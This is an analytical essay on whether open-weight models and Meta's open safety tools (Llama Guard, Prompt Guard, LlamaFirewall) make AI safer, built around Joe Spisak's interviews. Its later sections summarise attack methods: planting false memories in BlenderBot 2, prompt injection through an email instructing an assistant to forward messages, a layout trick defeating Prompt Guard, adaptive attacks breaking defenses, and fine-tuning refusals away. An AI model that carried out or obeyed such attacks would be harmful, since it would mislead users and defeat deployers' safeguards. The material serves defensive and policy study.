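# Joe Spisak's argument that open weights and open safety tools make AI safer

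## Joe Spisak and the argument he makes

Joe Spisak is a product executive who has spent much of his career on AI software that anyone can download. He led product work on PyTorch, a programming framework for building and training neural networks, and later on Llama, Meta's family of downloadable language models. He is now Vice President of Product and Head of Open Source at Reflection AI, a US start-up that develops open models. In interviews during his time at Meta, Spisak argued that models get safer when people outside the company can download them, try to break them, and run them with shared safety tools.

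Many people who worry about AI misuse lean toward keeping weights closed. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for abuse, cut off a user, and correct a fault for everybody at once, but it can do none of this to copies of a published model that other people already hold. The disagreement is largely about whether outside scrutiny and wide access are worth more than that control. Like Spisak, the signatories of a 2023 open letter from Mozilla, quoted in New America's *Responsible Use*, favored openness. They rejected the idea that only tight proprietary control can prevent large-scale harm as "naive at best, dangerous at worst."

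Spisak has also worked at Google and Amazon, according to SXSW London's speaker biography, *Joe Spisak*, and his last post at Meta was in Meta Superintelligence Labs. One of his former research teams worked on AI for mathematics by day and, by his account, trained the first Llama at night with the spare computing power it could gather. He then left for Google, returned in July 2023, the month Llama 2 came out, and began work on Llama 3. PyTorch (2025) still listed him under Meta among the planners of its 2025 conference, but by April 2026 he was speaking for Reflection. His interests are not limited to open models. The PyTorch Conference (2024) biography describes him as an angel investor in and adviser to several AI companies, including Anthropic, which does not release the weights of its Claude models.

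Most of what Spisak has said in print about openness and safety seems to come from three conversations. The fullest is Weights & Biases' *Bridging AI & Science*, a podcast interview with Lukas Biewald recorded in November 2023 and released that December. Its transcript is machine-made and garbled in places. The same month, he spoke briefly to a reporter for Axios' *Meta releases more security guidelines for AI models* (2023). The third is another podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Meta's Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*, from July 2024, two days after Meta released that model.

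### Weights, and what holding them allows

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. The "405B" in Llama 3.1 405B means the model has about 405 billion weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model or change it.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its developer also publishes the training data and code. Outsiders use a closed model by sending requests to a service that the developer or a partner runs, without access to the weights.

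The most common way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. This takes far less data and computing power than the original training. In the 2023 interview, Spisak said people had already derived about 11,000 downloadable models from Llama, including Chinese and German versions and one for conversations about fashion.

Fine-tuning can change what a model refuses to do as well as what it is good at, and the safety dispute begins here. Some safeguards against harmful use are part of the model, such as training to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. Others are separate from it, such as a safety classifier, a second model that labels prompts and answers as allowed or not. Meta's is called Llama Guard. The developer of a closed model controls both kinds of safeguard. With a downloaded model, the deployer, meaning the person or company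 that runs it, can fine-tune the refusals away or leave out the classifier. Meta (2024) conceded that a skilled developer with enough resources may remove the guardrails, in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US Commerce Department agency that was then consulting the public on open weights.

### Why "open source" is a disputed label

Spisak and Meta both call Llama open source. In software, the term generally means that anyone may read the source code, change it, share it, and use it for any purpose. Llama fits this definition poorly in two respects.

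Meta described Llama 2's licence as permissive but "not unrestricted." The model came with an Acceptable Use Policy that banned, among other things, breaking the law, planning activities that could kill or injure people, and deliberately deceiving others. Users also had to request access before they could download the model, and Biewald complained to Spisak about waiting hours for it. Spisak said this frustrated him too. He called the licence modified but not crazy, and thought the use policy was a good thing to have. With Llama 3.1, Meta loosened the terms to let developers use the model's output to improve other models. Spisak said this change took many meetings with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

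The other is the training data, which Meta does not publish. When Biewald asked why, Spisak mentioned competitive reasons. A few months later Meta gave the NTIA a different reason, privacy, and warned that forcing developers to open their datasets to third parties would greatly increase the risk. Both reasons may be true. But the missing data matters for an argument about scrutiny, because outsiders who have the weights but not the data can see that a model misbehaves but can't trace the behavior to the data it learned from.

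The term "open source" was made for software, not AI models. "AI is not software," Guy Podjarny, the founder of the security company Snyk, said in a 2025 talk reported in Computing's *'We're at the start of the hockey stick'*; it also consists of data, weights and methods. Withers's *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024) likewise argued that open-weight models bring only some of the benefits of open-source software. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* explained that the organization, which maintains the software definition, was still working on one for AI when it wrote to the NTIA. Meta told the agency that, since nobody had settled on a definition, it would count a model as open if the company made the weights publicly available, in a responsible way, for research and commercial use. "Open-weight" describes Llama more precisely.

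### The argument, and who has made which part of it

Spisak has never, in these interviews, laid his case out as a chain of premises. Put together from his remarks and from Meta's documents, it runs like this:

1. Models with open weights get more testing than closed ones.
2. What the testers find leads to fixes.
3. Shared safety tools let every deployer add protection.
4. Wide access helps defenders and spreads power, and it adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing technology and closed models already allow.

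Therefore open release makes the whole AI ecosystem safer.

Spisak concludes that openness makes AI safer, so the benefits he claims must be real and must together outweigh whatever harm the release adds. The claims about testing and fixing depend on each other, because if everyone can find a flaw but nobody can repair it, finding it mostly helps attackers.

Spisak has said more than once that outsiders test open models. In 2023 he told Biewald that Meta loves having its models out in the world because researchers test them hard, publish papers about their biases, and work out how to manipulate them. In July 2024 he told Sequoia Capital that when academics and companies red-team Llama (attack it on purpose to find its weaknesses) or try to jailbreak it, "we want people to do that to our models." He compared Llama to Linux, the open-source operating system, which he thinks is more secure because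 it is transparent. Meta, rather than Spisak, made the harsher criticism of closed models. It told the NTIA that closed developers must rely on in-house experts, that flaws in their models may go unnoticed for long periods, and that closed models create an "illusion of security."

Spisak also said in 2023 that once researchers understand a weakness, Meta can deal with it in the current generation of the model or in the next. Those are very different outcomes for someone running the current one. By July 2024 he was saying that safety components such as Llama Guard are easy to update separately, but "the core model is much more difficult." Meta was blunter, acknowledging that a developer can't patch released weights as it would ordinary software. As evidence that fixes happen anyway, it cited dozens of bug reports, feature requests and improvements since Llama 2, which it said had led to changes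 in the next generation and to better tools. This suggests that Meta learned from one release to the next, but it is little evidence that the copies of Llama 2 people kept using were fixed.

Spisak's position on shared tools is hard to distinguish from that of his employer, Meta. *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* (Meta, 2023) announced a project of open safety tools and tests to help developers "build responsibly." Spisak had given Biewald the reasoning a few weeks earlier. He compares the model to the kernel of an operating system, the core that everything else depends on, and trust and safety to something like antivirus software. A company that adapts a model from elsewhere may not know whether the result is safe, so it needs ways to check. It also needs to set its own rules, because companies differ on which requests are harmful. Spisak therefore wanted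 common standards, which Meta was helping to develop through the industry group MLCommons, and tools that each deployer could adjust to its own policy.

He did not pretend that the standards existed yet. There was "no real ground truth" for evaluating models, he told Axios, and the field needed to build a community to standardise the work. This is a candid thing to say while launching a set of safety tests, and it cuts into his own case. If nobody agrees on how to measure whether a model is safe, then it is also hard to show that a tool has made it safer. (There is a plainer limit too. Publishing a tool lets a deployer use it; nothing in the argument makes anyone do so.)

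The last premise combines several claims, and it is where Spisak and Meta differ most. Both emphasize spreading power. Spisak told Sequoia Capital that Meta wanted to "democratize this technology," and he advised founders to own their weights rather than be "held hostage" by a supplier who keeps them. In 2023 he had pointed to what he said were thousands of start-ups building on Llama, and to firms that could run it in their own data centres without sending their data to anyone.

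The claim about marginal risk, by contrast, rests on Meta's filing. Meta argued that criminals can write phishing emails without a language model and that language models are good at spotting them, so an open model adds little danger there and also helps defenders. Meta took the method from a group at Stanford and Princeton, who summarised their findings for the same consultation (Stanford HAI, 2024). In six of the seven areas of misuse they looked at, they found that existing studies did not give persuasive evidence of marginal risk from open models, because the studies left out questions such as what people could already do with older technology or how defences would adapt. The exception was child sexual abuse material, where a 2023 study by Thiel and colleagues did show added risk. The premise needs something close to good studies showing that open models don't add risk, and a lack of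 good studies showing that they do is weaker evidence.

When Spisak has talked about risk, he has weighed it against the benefits. "The good, I would say, should outweigh the harms," he told Biewald. Someone could accept this and still think that an open release adds a good deal of danger, as long as the benefits were larger. Spisak was reluctant to dwell on bioweapons, a topic of that month's AI summit, but he allowed that nothing was impossible with these models. He also said outright that they carry inherent risk and that a determined person can jailbreak any of them.

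So the full conclusion comes from Meta. In a passage that does not mention Spisak, the company told the NTIA that the security benefits of openness, "in general, make open foundation models a safer option," though it added that not every model should be open. Spisak's closest statement is milder. He said in 2023 that transparent and open is the way to go, though there may be a case for both open and closed models. In 2024 he again saw room for the two side by side, as with Linux and Windows, and called that "totally fine," which suggests he did not see closed models as the dangerous option.

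### Products, competitors and the question of recall

Safety is only one of Spisak's reasons for openness, and by his own account it was not Meta's main one. He told Sequoia Capital that Meta does not sell access to models as a cloud business, and that it released Llama because it believed doing so would "help build better Meta products," which he called the ultimate goal.

He had learned this from PyTorch. Researchers elsewhere published new methods as PyTorch code, and Meta's engineers could try them almost at once because they used the same framework. In his example, Meta released datasets, such as one of hateful memes, and saw outside work improve week by week on problems that its own content-moderation systems also faced. This is a good example of outsiders helping with safety, but sharing a framework and a dataset is different from releasing the weights of a general-purpose model.

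When Sonya Huang, one of the Sequoia hosts, asked for the primary argument against open-sourcing Llama 3.1, Spisak named competition, meaning whether Meta wanted to give its technology away. This did not worry him much because the company was moving so fast. He did not mention misuse, though he had heard the concern before. Eight months earlier, Biewald had asked him directly whether it would be impossible to take an open model back if someone found a way to get dangerous information out of it.

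Spisak granted Biewald's premise, saying that this is the nature of open source in a lot of ways. He then made his remark about the good outweighing the harms and the comparison with Windows, whose users must trust a paternalistic owner to make sure everything is all right. This argument has some force as a general case for openness, but it falls short as a reply to Biewald because being able to inspect a system doesn't help retrieve a copy from someone who means harm.

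### Since the move to Reflection

The public record of Spisak's time at Reflection is thin and consists mostly of programme notes that other people wrote. On 7 April 2026 he gave a ten-minute keynote in Paris, PyTorch Conference Europe's *Community Led Open Source RL* (2026). RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The short summary from PyTorch (2026) is about open collaboration and does not mention safety. On 2 June he appeared with Mary Hubbard of WordPress in SXSW London's *Open Models, Open Future* (2026). The organisers said the session would discuss how to build AI "without concentrated control" and why closed Western labs and Chinese open models are a false choice. A session on 30 September, CoreWeave's *Why Reflection AI Is Making the Open Intelligence Bet* (2026), was to make the case for open foundation models and for keeping them accessible to everyone.

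His employer, Reflection AI, makes a similar argument. It says it stays open so that the power of superintelligence "is not captured by a few," and like him it cites Linux, along with the open protocols of the internet. If these texts reflect Spisak's current thinking, his emphasis has shifted from testing and fixing towards who holds power. They may not, since none of them is in his words.

Reflection released the weights of Beam, its first open model, on 16 October 2026, a day after Meta released Muse Spark Open (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Spisak's fullest published account of why such a release should make AI safer was almost three years old by then, and the model he had in mind was Llama 2.

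## Does public scrutiny make a model safer?

When Spisak compares Llama to Linux, he draws on an argument that programmers have made about open-source software since the 1990s. The best-known version comes from Eric Raymond, a programmer who watched Linus Torvalds build Linux with volunteers across the internet. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his book *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond summed up why he thought this worked as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," which he named Linus's law. His longer version is that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost any problem and someone will see how to fix it. People who apply this many-eyes claim to AI argue that flaws are found and fixed sooner when everyone can inspect a system.

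Raymond was describing how Linux was developed. Its users could read the code and repair it themselves, and repairs reached people fast because Torvalds sometimes released more than one new version a day in the early days. Torvalds corrected Raymond's first wording, saying that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands and fixes it. He thought finding it was "the bigger challenge." With language models, fixing a problem may well be harder than finding it.

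For scrutiny to protect anyone, someone has to find the flaw and report it to people who can fix it. Those people then have to make and distribute a fix, and everyone running the flawed version has to install it. If any of these steps fails, the flaw stays in use.

### Heartbleed, from discovery to patch

OpenSSL is a free library of encryption code that a large share of the world's web servers rely on. At the end of 2011 the project added a feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the same message back. The new code did not check that the stated length was correct, so an attacker could send almost nothing, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and get back other data from the server's memory, possibly including passwords and encryption keys.

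*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, reports that OpenSSL released the flawed version on 14 March 2012 and that Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found the flaw on 21 March 2014. Anyone could have read the faulty code during those two years. According to Schneier on Security's *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014), thousands of large companies used the code and nobody took the time to review it after its release, though in retrospect the mistake should have been obvious.

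Codenomicon, a security firm, found the Heartbleed flaw independently on 2 April. Its chief executive, David Chartier, said in International Business Times' *Heartbleed Bug* that the firm bombarded the software with unexpected messages and watched how it reacted. Testers can do that without reading the source code, so this discovery is weak evidence for the value of publishing the code.

The later steps went better. Google told the OpenSSL team on 1 April, eleven days after Mehta's discovery, and the team released a patch on 7 April. The patch added a simple check that discards any message whose stated length exceeds its actual length. Within 48 hours of the announcement, every vulnerable site among the 500 most popular had installed it. Smaller sites were slower. Among the top million, 11% of those using encrypted connections were still vulnerable after two days, and 3% after almost two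 months. The announcement also alerted attackers. Durumeric and colleagues found no sign of attacks before it, but they found attempts from almost 700 sources afterwards, starting in less than a day.

So disclosure began a race, and most defenders could win it because a patch was ready and they had every reason to install it.

Meta used this history in its 2024 comments to the NTIA, writing that Heartbleed, Shellshock, Spectre and Meltdown "were all identified and addressed by the open source ..." Meta gave no source and overstated the community's role. The OpenSSL project did fix Heartbleed, but an engineer at Google and a commercial security firm found it. Shellshock was a flaw in Bash, an open-source command-line program, so it is a relevant example. Spectre and Meltdown are flaws in processor designs, which chipmakers do not publish. Open-source developers helped to work around them in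 operating systems, but reading Linux code could not have removed the flaws from the chips. If anything, these two cases suggest that outsiders can find serious flaws in closed products.

### The same steps for a Llama model

Meta's filing also mentions a flaw in Llama 2 itself. In February 2024, seven months after the model's release, Fengqing Jiang and colleagues published ArtPrompt, a way to get models to answer forbidden requests by drawing words as pictures made of keyboard characters. The research covered both closed and open models. Researchers found and reported this flaw successfully, and far faster than Heartbleed, although anyone can also learn the trick from a public paper.

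Flaws in a model's weights are generally harder to fix than flaws in ordinary code. OpenSSL's programmers could point to the faulty lines, but a model's behavior comes from billions of numbers that no one can read as instructions. Withers told the NTIA that isolating a specific bug or backdoor in such a network is impractical, and that even a well-understood weakness is generally hard to remove robustly. Meta similarly said that developers can apply a fix to the surrounding code everywhere, but that a change to the weights often has to be tailored to the model or requires retraining. Meta responded to ArtPrompt by noting the findings for future benchmark work, which is sensible but doesn't repair Llama 2.

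If Meta did train a corrected version, it could publish the new weights but, as its concession about patching implies, could not install them on anyone else's machine. A company that had fine-tuned Llama 2 would have to download the new version and fine-tune it again. The same goes for the thousands of other models derived from Llama. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the developer cannot ensure that all copies receive a safety update, or roll them all back.

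People are more likely to install a fix when the flaw hurts them. A shop whose customer-service bot can be tricked into insulting people will probably want the new version, much like the owner of a web server in 2014. Someone who downloaded Llama to get forbidden answers will not, because the flaw is useful to them. Withers argued more generally that publishing code helps protect users from attacks on the programs they run, but that a powerful model also brings a risk that its operator will misuse it.

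A recall would deal with that operator, but Meta told the NTIA that "determined, well-resourced, and capable actors" could overcome any technical method it knew of for regaining control of released weights.

Meta had two replies. The first is that people with bad intentions who find a flaw in a closed model are also unlikely to report it, so its owner has to notice the problem alone. This is true, but the owner can at least look at incoming requests. Access to the weights also seems to help people find especially strong attacks, as Withers noted, whether or not they plan to report them.

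Meta's other reply was that if someone steals a closed model, only its developer knows enough to limit the damage, because no outsider has had a chance to study it. This is a good reason to let outsiders test closed models before anything goes wrong. But their testing would not help fix the stolen copy, which the developer can't change any more than it could a published one.

### What outside testing has produced

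Meta's most specific example of scrutiny at work is BlenderBot, a series of research chatbots it released before Llama. Meta told the NTIA that researchers found they could trick BlenderBot 2 into remembering misinformation, "ensuring that BlenderBot 3 was more resistant to such attacks."

*Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's* (Atkins, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes how to plant false claims in the memory of BlenderBot 2, a chatbot that stored notes about its users to bring up in later conversations. The bot rarely stored plain statements about the news, but it would store them if they came attached to something personal, such as a favorite ice cream. The team paired 15 false claims with 10 personal statements, and the bot stored the false claim in 114 of the 150 combinations. They then filled the conversation with unrelated chat before asking about the topic. When the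 bot relied on its memory alone, 59.4% of its answers contained the false claim, compared with 13.3% when nobody had planted it.

Running the model on their own machines clearly helped the researchers. They could run 12,890 automated conversations, with a control group, and watch the memories form. The full-size BlenderBot 3 was too large for them to run, so they tested it through Meta's public demo and got only a few examples. Their original falsehoods no longer worked there, most likely because of a new filter for sensitive topics, but less familiar ones still worked.

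The next model resisted the known attacks better, but it is less clear whether outside testing was the reason. BlenderBot 3 came out in August 2022, eight months before the study. Meta may have heard about the problem earlier or from somebody else, but *BlenderBot 3* (Meta AI, 2022), the announcement that Meta's filing cites, does not mention outside tests of the older bot's memory. It puts much more weight on the public demo, which it describes as the most stringent safety test and which had already collected 70,000 conversations. A company can also run a public demo of a closed model.

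The rest of Meta's evidence also concerns what happened after release. The company did not say how many of the bug reports after Llama 2's release concerned safety. It also credited OPT, a language model it released in 2022, with enabling advances in watermarking at the University of Maryland. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text that lets software recognize the text as machine-made. This work contributes to safety research, and developers of closed models can use it too. It does little for the copies of OPT already in circulation, because anyone running one can leave the watermark out.

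The best argument for open weights is that outsiders can hardly do some kinds of research without them. Interpretability researchers study how a model produces its behavior, often by examining activity inside the network. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) asked which scientific questions each kind of model can answer. For studies of internal mechanisms, they answered "No" for closed models and "Sometimes" for open-weight ones, since researchers may also need the training data or code. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise lists some alignment research, which aims to make models do what people intend, as requiring direct access to the weights.

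Researchers use that access on a large scale. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific papers for studies that used language models. In the first half of 2026, open-weight models appeared in 87.2% of papers that used several model families and 44.0% of papers that used only one. These figures cover all kinds of research, from medicine to linguistics, so they measure how common open weights are in science rather than how many people are looking for safety flaws.

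OpenAI's mostly closed GPT family was still the most common in papers that used several model families, at 64.6%, which complicates Spisak's premise that open models get more testing than closed ones. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was close behind at 62.1%, while Llama had fallen from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3%. Publishing the weights makes deeper study possible, but how many people do it depends on the model. A little-used open model could easily get less attention than a famous closed one. OpenSSL's code was public, but it got little attention while people assumed someone else was reading it.

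Nearly all of this evidence supports the claim that scrutiny of today's open models can make later models and tools safer. Spisak's argument also depends on some benefit to people who use, or are exposed to, the copies already released, and there is little evidence of that. Meta said it uses what the community finds to improve "future releases of our models" and the safety tools around them. Those tools can protect people who run an old copy if the deployer adds them, but they don't change its weights.

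Open models also did not prove safer in the one direct comparison at hand. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a median safety-violation rate of 72.8% for 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for 26 closed ones. Differences in size and age may explain part of the gap, and one older closed model, a version of GPT-3.5, had a rate of 93.3%. The study did not measure how much scrutiny each model had received, so it can't show that openness made models less safe. However, its results make it harder to assume that public testing has already given open models a safety advantage.

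### How far access to closed models could go

Developers of closed models can also use outside testers, as other parts of Meta's filing show. At the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023, more than 2,500 people attacked models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Meta also acknowledged that some adversarial testing requires only the access an ordinary user has. It thought an easy interface was better than a file of weights for a large group of testers imitating typical users. It wanted testers to have the weights for deeper analysis and for imitating attackers who are more likely to have them, such as hostile states.

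A chat window is poorly suited to careful science, though, and Michaelov and colleagues describe three obstacles. Providers change their models, sometimes without announcing it. Between March and June 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's performance on a prime-number test shifted by as much as 60%. Providers also add hidden instructions and filters, so a tester who sees a refusal cannot tell whether the model or a filter produced it. Finally, they withhold information that researchers need to judge the model's confidence, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word.

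Providers could remove much of this. They could let researchers choose an exact version, keep old versions available for years, and host the bare model without the filters. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that guaranteed the first two. Safety and research can conflict, because replacing a faulty model for everyone overnight also takes the old version away from the people studying it. A provider could keep retired versions available only to approved researchers, which would preserve most of the safety benefit of the update.

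To study a model's internals, outsiders would need access to the network itself, perhaps on the provider's computers, and not just a better chat service. Meta has limited access to some of its models in a similar way. It gave the first Llama to researchers before it moved to commercial releases, offered the largest BlenderBot 3 only to approved applicants, and restricted its Audiobox speech model to a small group because of worries about voice impersonation. Such access lets outsiders look for flaws while the developer can still decide not to publish the model.

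Letting a company approve researchers for access to its model would not fully replace open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a wider pool of people who can study and test a model among the benefits of open release, and that pool will be narrower if the company must approve each applicant. The company could also turn away a critic or end a project whose results it disliked, while researchers who already have the weights can continue without its permission.

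## What open safety tools can and cannot do

A company that built a product on Llama 2 can't easily fix the model, but it can put a filter in front of it. Spisak told Sequoia Capital in July 2024 that safety components are much easier to update than the core model. This applies to deployers as well as to Meta, since either can switch to a better filter without retraining the main model.

Open safety tools provide real protection, but how much a deployer gets depends on how often the tools are wrong and whether the deployer wants the protection.

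### The parts of Purple Llama

The name Purple Llama comes from computer security, where a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it. Meta wanted its project to do both. In the launch announcement, Meta recommended that developers check all of a model's inputs and outputs against content rules suited to the application.

Llama Guard is a language model that checks conversations for unsafe content. Meta made the first version by fine-tuning a small Llama 2 model on about 14,000 labelled prompts and answers (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). The deployer's software sends it a conversation and a list of hazard categories, and it outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the category. Because the list is part of the input, a deployer can remove a category or rewrite its definition. A typical application runs the check on the user's message and again on the model's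 answer.

Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, has 12 billion weights and can also read images. It uses 14 categories, 13 of them from the hazard list of MLCommons, the industry group through which Spisak hoped to get common standards. Running a second model on every message costs money. Spisak said Meta's internal versions of Llama Guard used a model with 8 billion weights, which was "kind of expensive to run," and that the company was trying much smaller ones.

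CyberSecEval tests models but does not block harmful output. The first version, described in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), measured how often a model suggests insecure code and how often it helps with a cyberattack when asked. In the code test, models completed programs at points where human programmers had written something insecure, and the researchers then scanned the results for known insecure patterns. Across seven models, 30% of the suggestions were vulnerable, and the models complied with 53% of the requests for help with attacks. The more capable models tended to suggest insecure code more often. Later versions added tests for other risks, and CyberSecEval 4 (2025) also tests defensive skills such as repairing vulnerable code.

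These tests give developers a common way to evaluate models, which Spisak said the field lacked. But they evaluate the model as the developer released it, and a deployer may run a different version.

### One million messages

According to Meta's model card, the Llama Guard 4 classifier catches 69% of harmful items in English text (its recall) and wrongly flags 11% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

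Suppose a service receives one million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, and blocks whatever Llama Guard 4 flags. If the published rates hold, the result is:

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |
| Harmless messages | 109,890 | 889,110 | 999,000 |

The filter stops more than two-thirds of the harmful messages, but only about one in 160 of the messages it blocks is harmful. Harmless messages are so much more common that even a modest error rate on them produces far more wrong blocks than correct ones. In Meta's tests in other languages, recall was lower, at 43%, and so was the false-positive rate, at 3%. At those rates, the filter would catch 430 harmful messages in the same million, miss 570 and wrongly block 29,970 harmless ones.

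Results on real traffic would probably be somewhat better. Meta also published a combined score, F1, of 61% for English. Together with the recall, this implies that about 55% of the flagged test items were harmful and that harmful items made up roughly a sixth of the test set. The test set is likely to contain many borderline cases, whereas most real messages are ordinary requests, such as for recipes or help with spreadsheets. The false-positive rate on ordinary chat could therefore be much lower, but a deployer would have to measure it.

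The 310 missed messages may not all lead to harmful answers, because the main model may refuse or the second check may catch the answer. But people can try again. If each attempt had an independent 31% chance of passing, a user who sent three messages would have about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one through. A deployer who tracks accounts can suspend someone after repeated flags. Much of a filter's value therefore depends on whether the service around it has people to review flags and the power to cut users off.

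### Prompt injection

Llama Guard is designed to detect harmful content, but an attack on an AI application does not have to contain any. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the application passes to a model, such as a web page or an email. For example, an email might include an instruction to forward the user's other messages. An AI assistant may follow it because models do not reliably separate their user's instructions from the other text they process.

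The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", was disappointed by how little Purple Llama did about it. In *Announcing Purple Llama*, Willison (2023) found only one mention of it, in the accompanying guide for developers. The guide wrongly described it as an attempt to get around content restrictions. He thought prompt injection mattered far more than either of the things CyberSecEval measured. He suspected that Meta's researchers, like everyone else, had no idea how to fix it.

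Meta's CyberSecEval 2, published in April 2024, added tests for prompt injection. Between 26% and 41% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. That July, Meta released Prompt Guard, a very small classifier with 86 million weights, designed to detect attempts to override a model's instructions.

Within a week of the release of Meta's Prompt Guard, Aman Priyanshu of the security company Robust Intelligence found that attackers could defeat it with a trivial change to the layout of their text. The Register reported that this change raised the success rate of attacks from under 3% to nearly 100%. Priyanshu found the flaw by comparing Prompt Guard's weights with those of the public Microsoft model that Meta had built it from. Meta hardened the next version, Prompt Guard 2, against this kind of trick. In Meta's own tests, Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks at a false-positive rate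 of 1%, compared with 21.2% for the original.

This is a better example of the many-eyes claim than most in Meta's filing to the NTIA. An outsider used open weights to find a safety flaw, and the developer shipped a fix that deployers could install without changing their main model. It worked because the flawed part was a small, replaceable component, as Spisak had said.

Prompt Guard 2 is now one of three parts of LlamaFirewall, a system for protecting AI agents, which are models that take actions such as sending email or running code. AlignmentCheck uses a language model to read the agent's reasoning for signs that it has stopped pursuing the user's goal, and CodeShield scans code that the agent writes. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa et al., 2025) reports tests of Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted instructions. Without protection,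 17.6% of the attacks succeeded. Prompt Guard 2 reduced this to 7.5%, and adding AlignmentCheck reduced it to 1.75%. With both tools, the agents completed 42.7% of their tasks, down from 47.7% without protection.

That is a large improvement over 2023, though these attacks were not designed to beat LlamaFirewall. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defenses, including Prompt Guard, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Willison's hunch has therefore held up fairly well. Anyone can download an open filter and practice against it in private, so a deployer should expect determined attackers to succeed more often than the published rates suggest.

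### When the deployer is the attacker

So far, the deployer has been an honest company, and the attacker has been one of its users or a stranger who writes to those users. But someone who wants harmful answers can download the model and run it without Llama Guard, since nobody else can make them use it. Even a perfect classifier would then catch none of the 1,000 harmful messages in the example.

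Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index for AI models. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services, including any filters, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. It says this imitates how a motivated actor could approach each kind of model. This is the right test for misuse by someone who holds the weights, and if anything it is lenient, because such a person can also change the model. Some companies that deploy open models may still find it unfair, since their own products have filters.

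Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals by accident as well as on purpose. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that training on ordinary, harmless data could weaken a model's refusals. An honest company that adapts an open model to its own business may therefore make it less safe without noticing. Shared tests are useful because the company can run them before and after fine-tuning to see what changed.

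### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Developers of open models have tried two main responses to people deliberately removing a model's refusals. One is to check before release that the model would not be very dangerous even without them. The other is to try to build in limits that are hard to train away.

OpenAI took the first course with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. It released them on 5 August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence, together with a usage policy, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Before the release, OpenAI's researchers modified the larger model as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that they trained it until it almost never refused, then trained it further to be as capable as they could make it in biology and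 hacking. They gave it web browsing for the biology work.

The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" danger threshold in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models of the time, such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, but it did not greatly advance what open-weight models could do. OpenAI took this as a reason to go ahead.

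This is a much more realistic test than counting refusals in the released version, because it assumes that the safeguards will fail. But it doesn't support the claim that safety tools make open release safe. On this reasoning, gpt-oss was acceptable because it wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous and similar models were already public. A more capable model could fail the same test. The result also depends on how well OpenAI's researchers imitated an attacker, and later attackers will have better techniques and more data.

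*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, took the other approach and removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data, because a model can't easily reveal what it never learned. The researchers used a keyword list to flag suspect documents and a classifier to judge those more carefully, which added less than 1% to the computation. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on the unfiltered data.

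The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests, but scored close to chance on questions about dangerous biology. To see whether this would last, the team fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biothreat-related text, over as many as 10,000 training steps. According to the researchers, the filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models whose developers had added safeguards after the main training.

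The researchers themselves reported limits to filtering. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so a model with a search tool might look up what it lacks. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out papers on particular pathogens, but skill at attacking software overlaps heavily with skill at writing it, and few developers would give up coding ability. The filtered models, with 6.9 billion weights, were also much smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

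Other researchers have tried to make refusals themselves hard to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported protection that lasted through hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. A few months later, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that small changes to the attack could break it. Outsiders have often broken new defenses in computer security, so a new one deserves some suspicion until people outside the team have attacked it.

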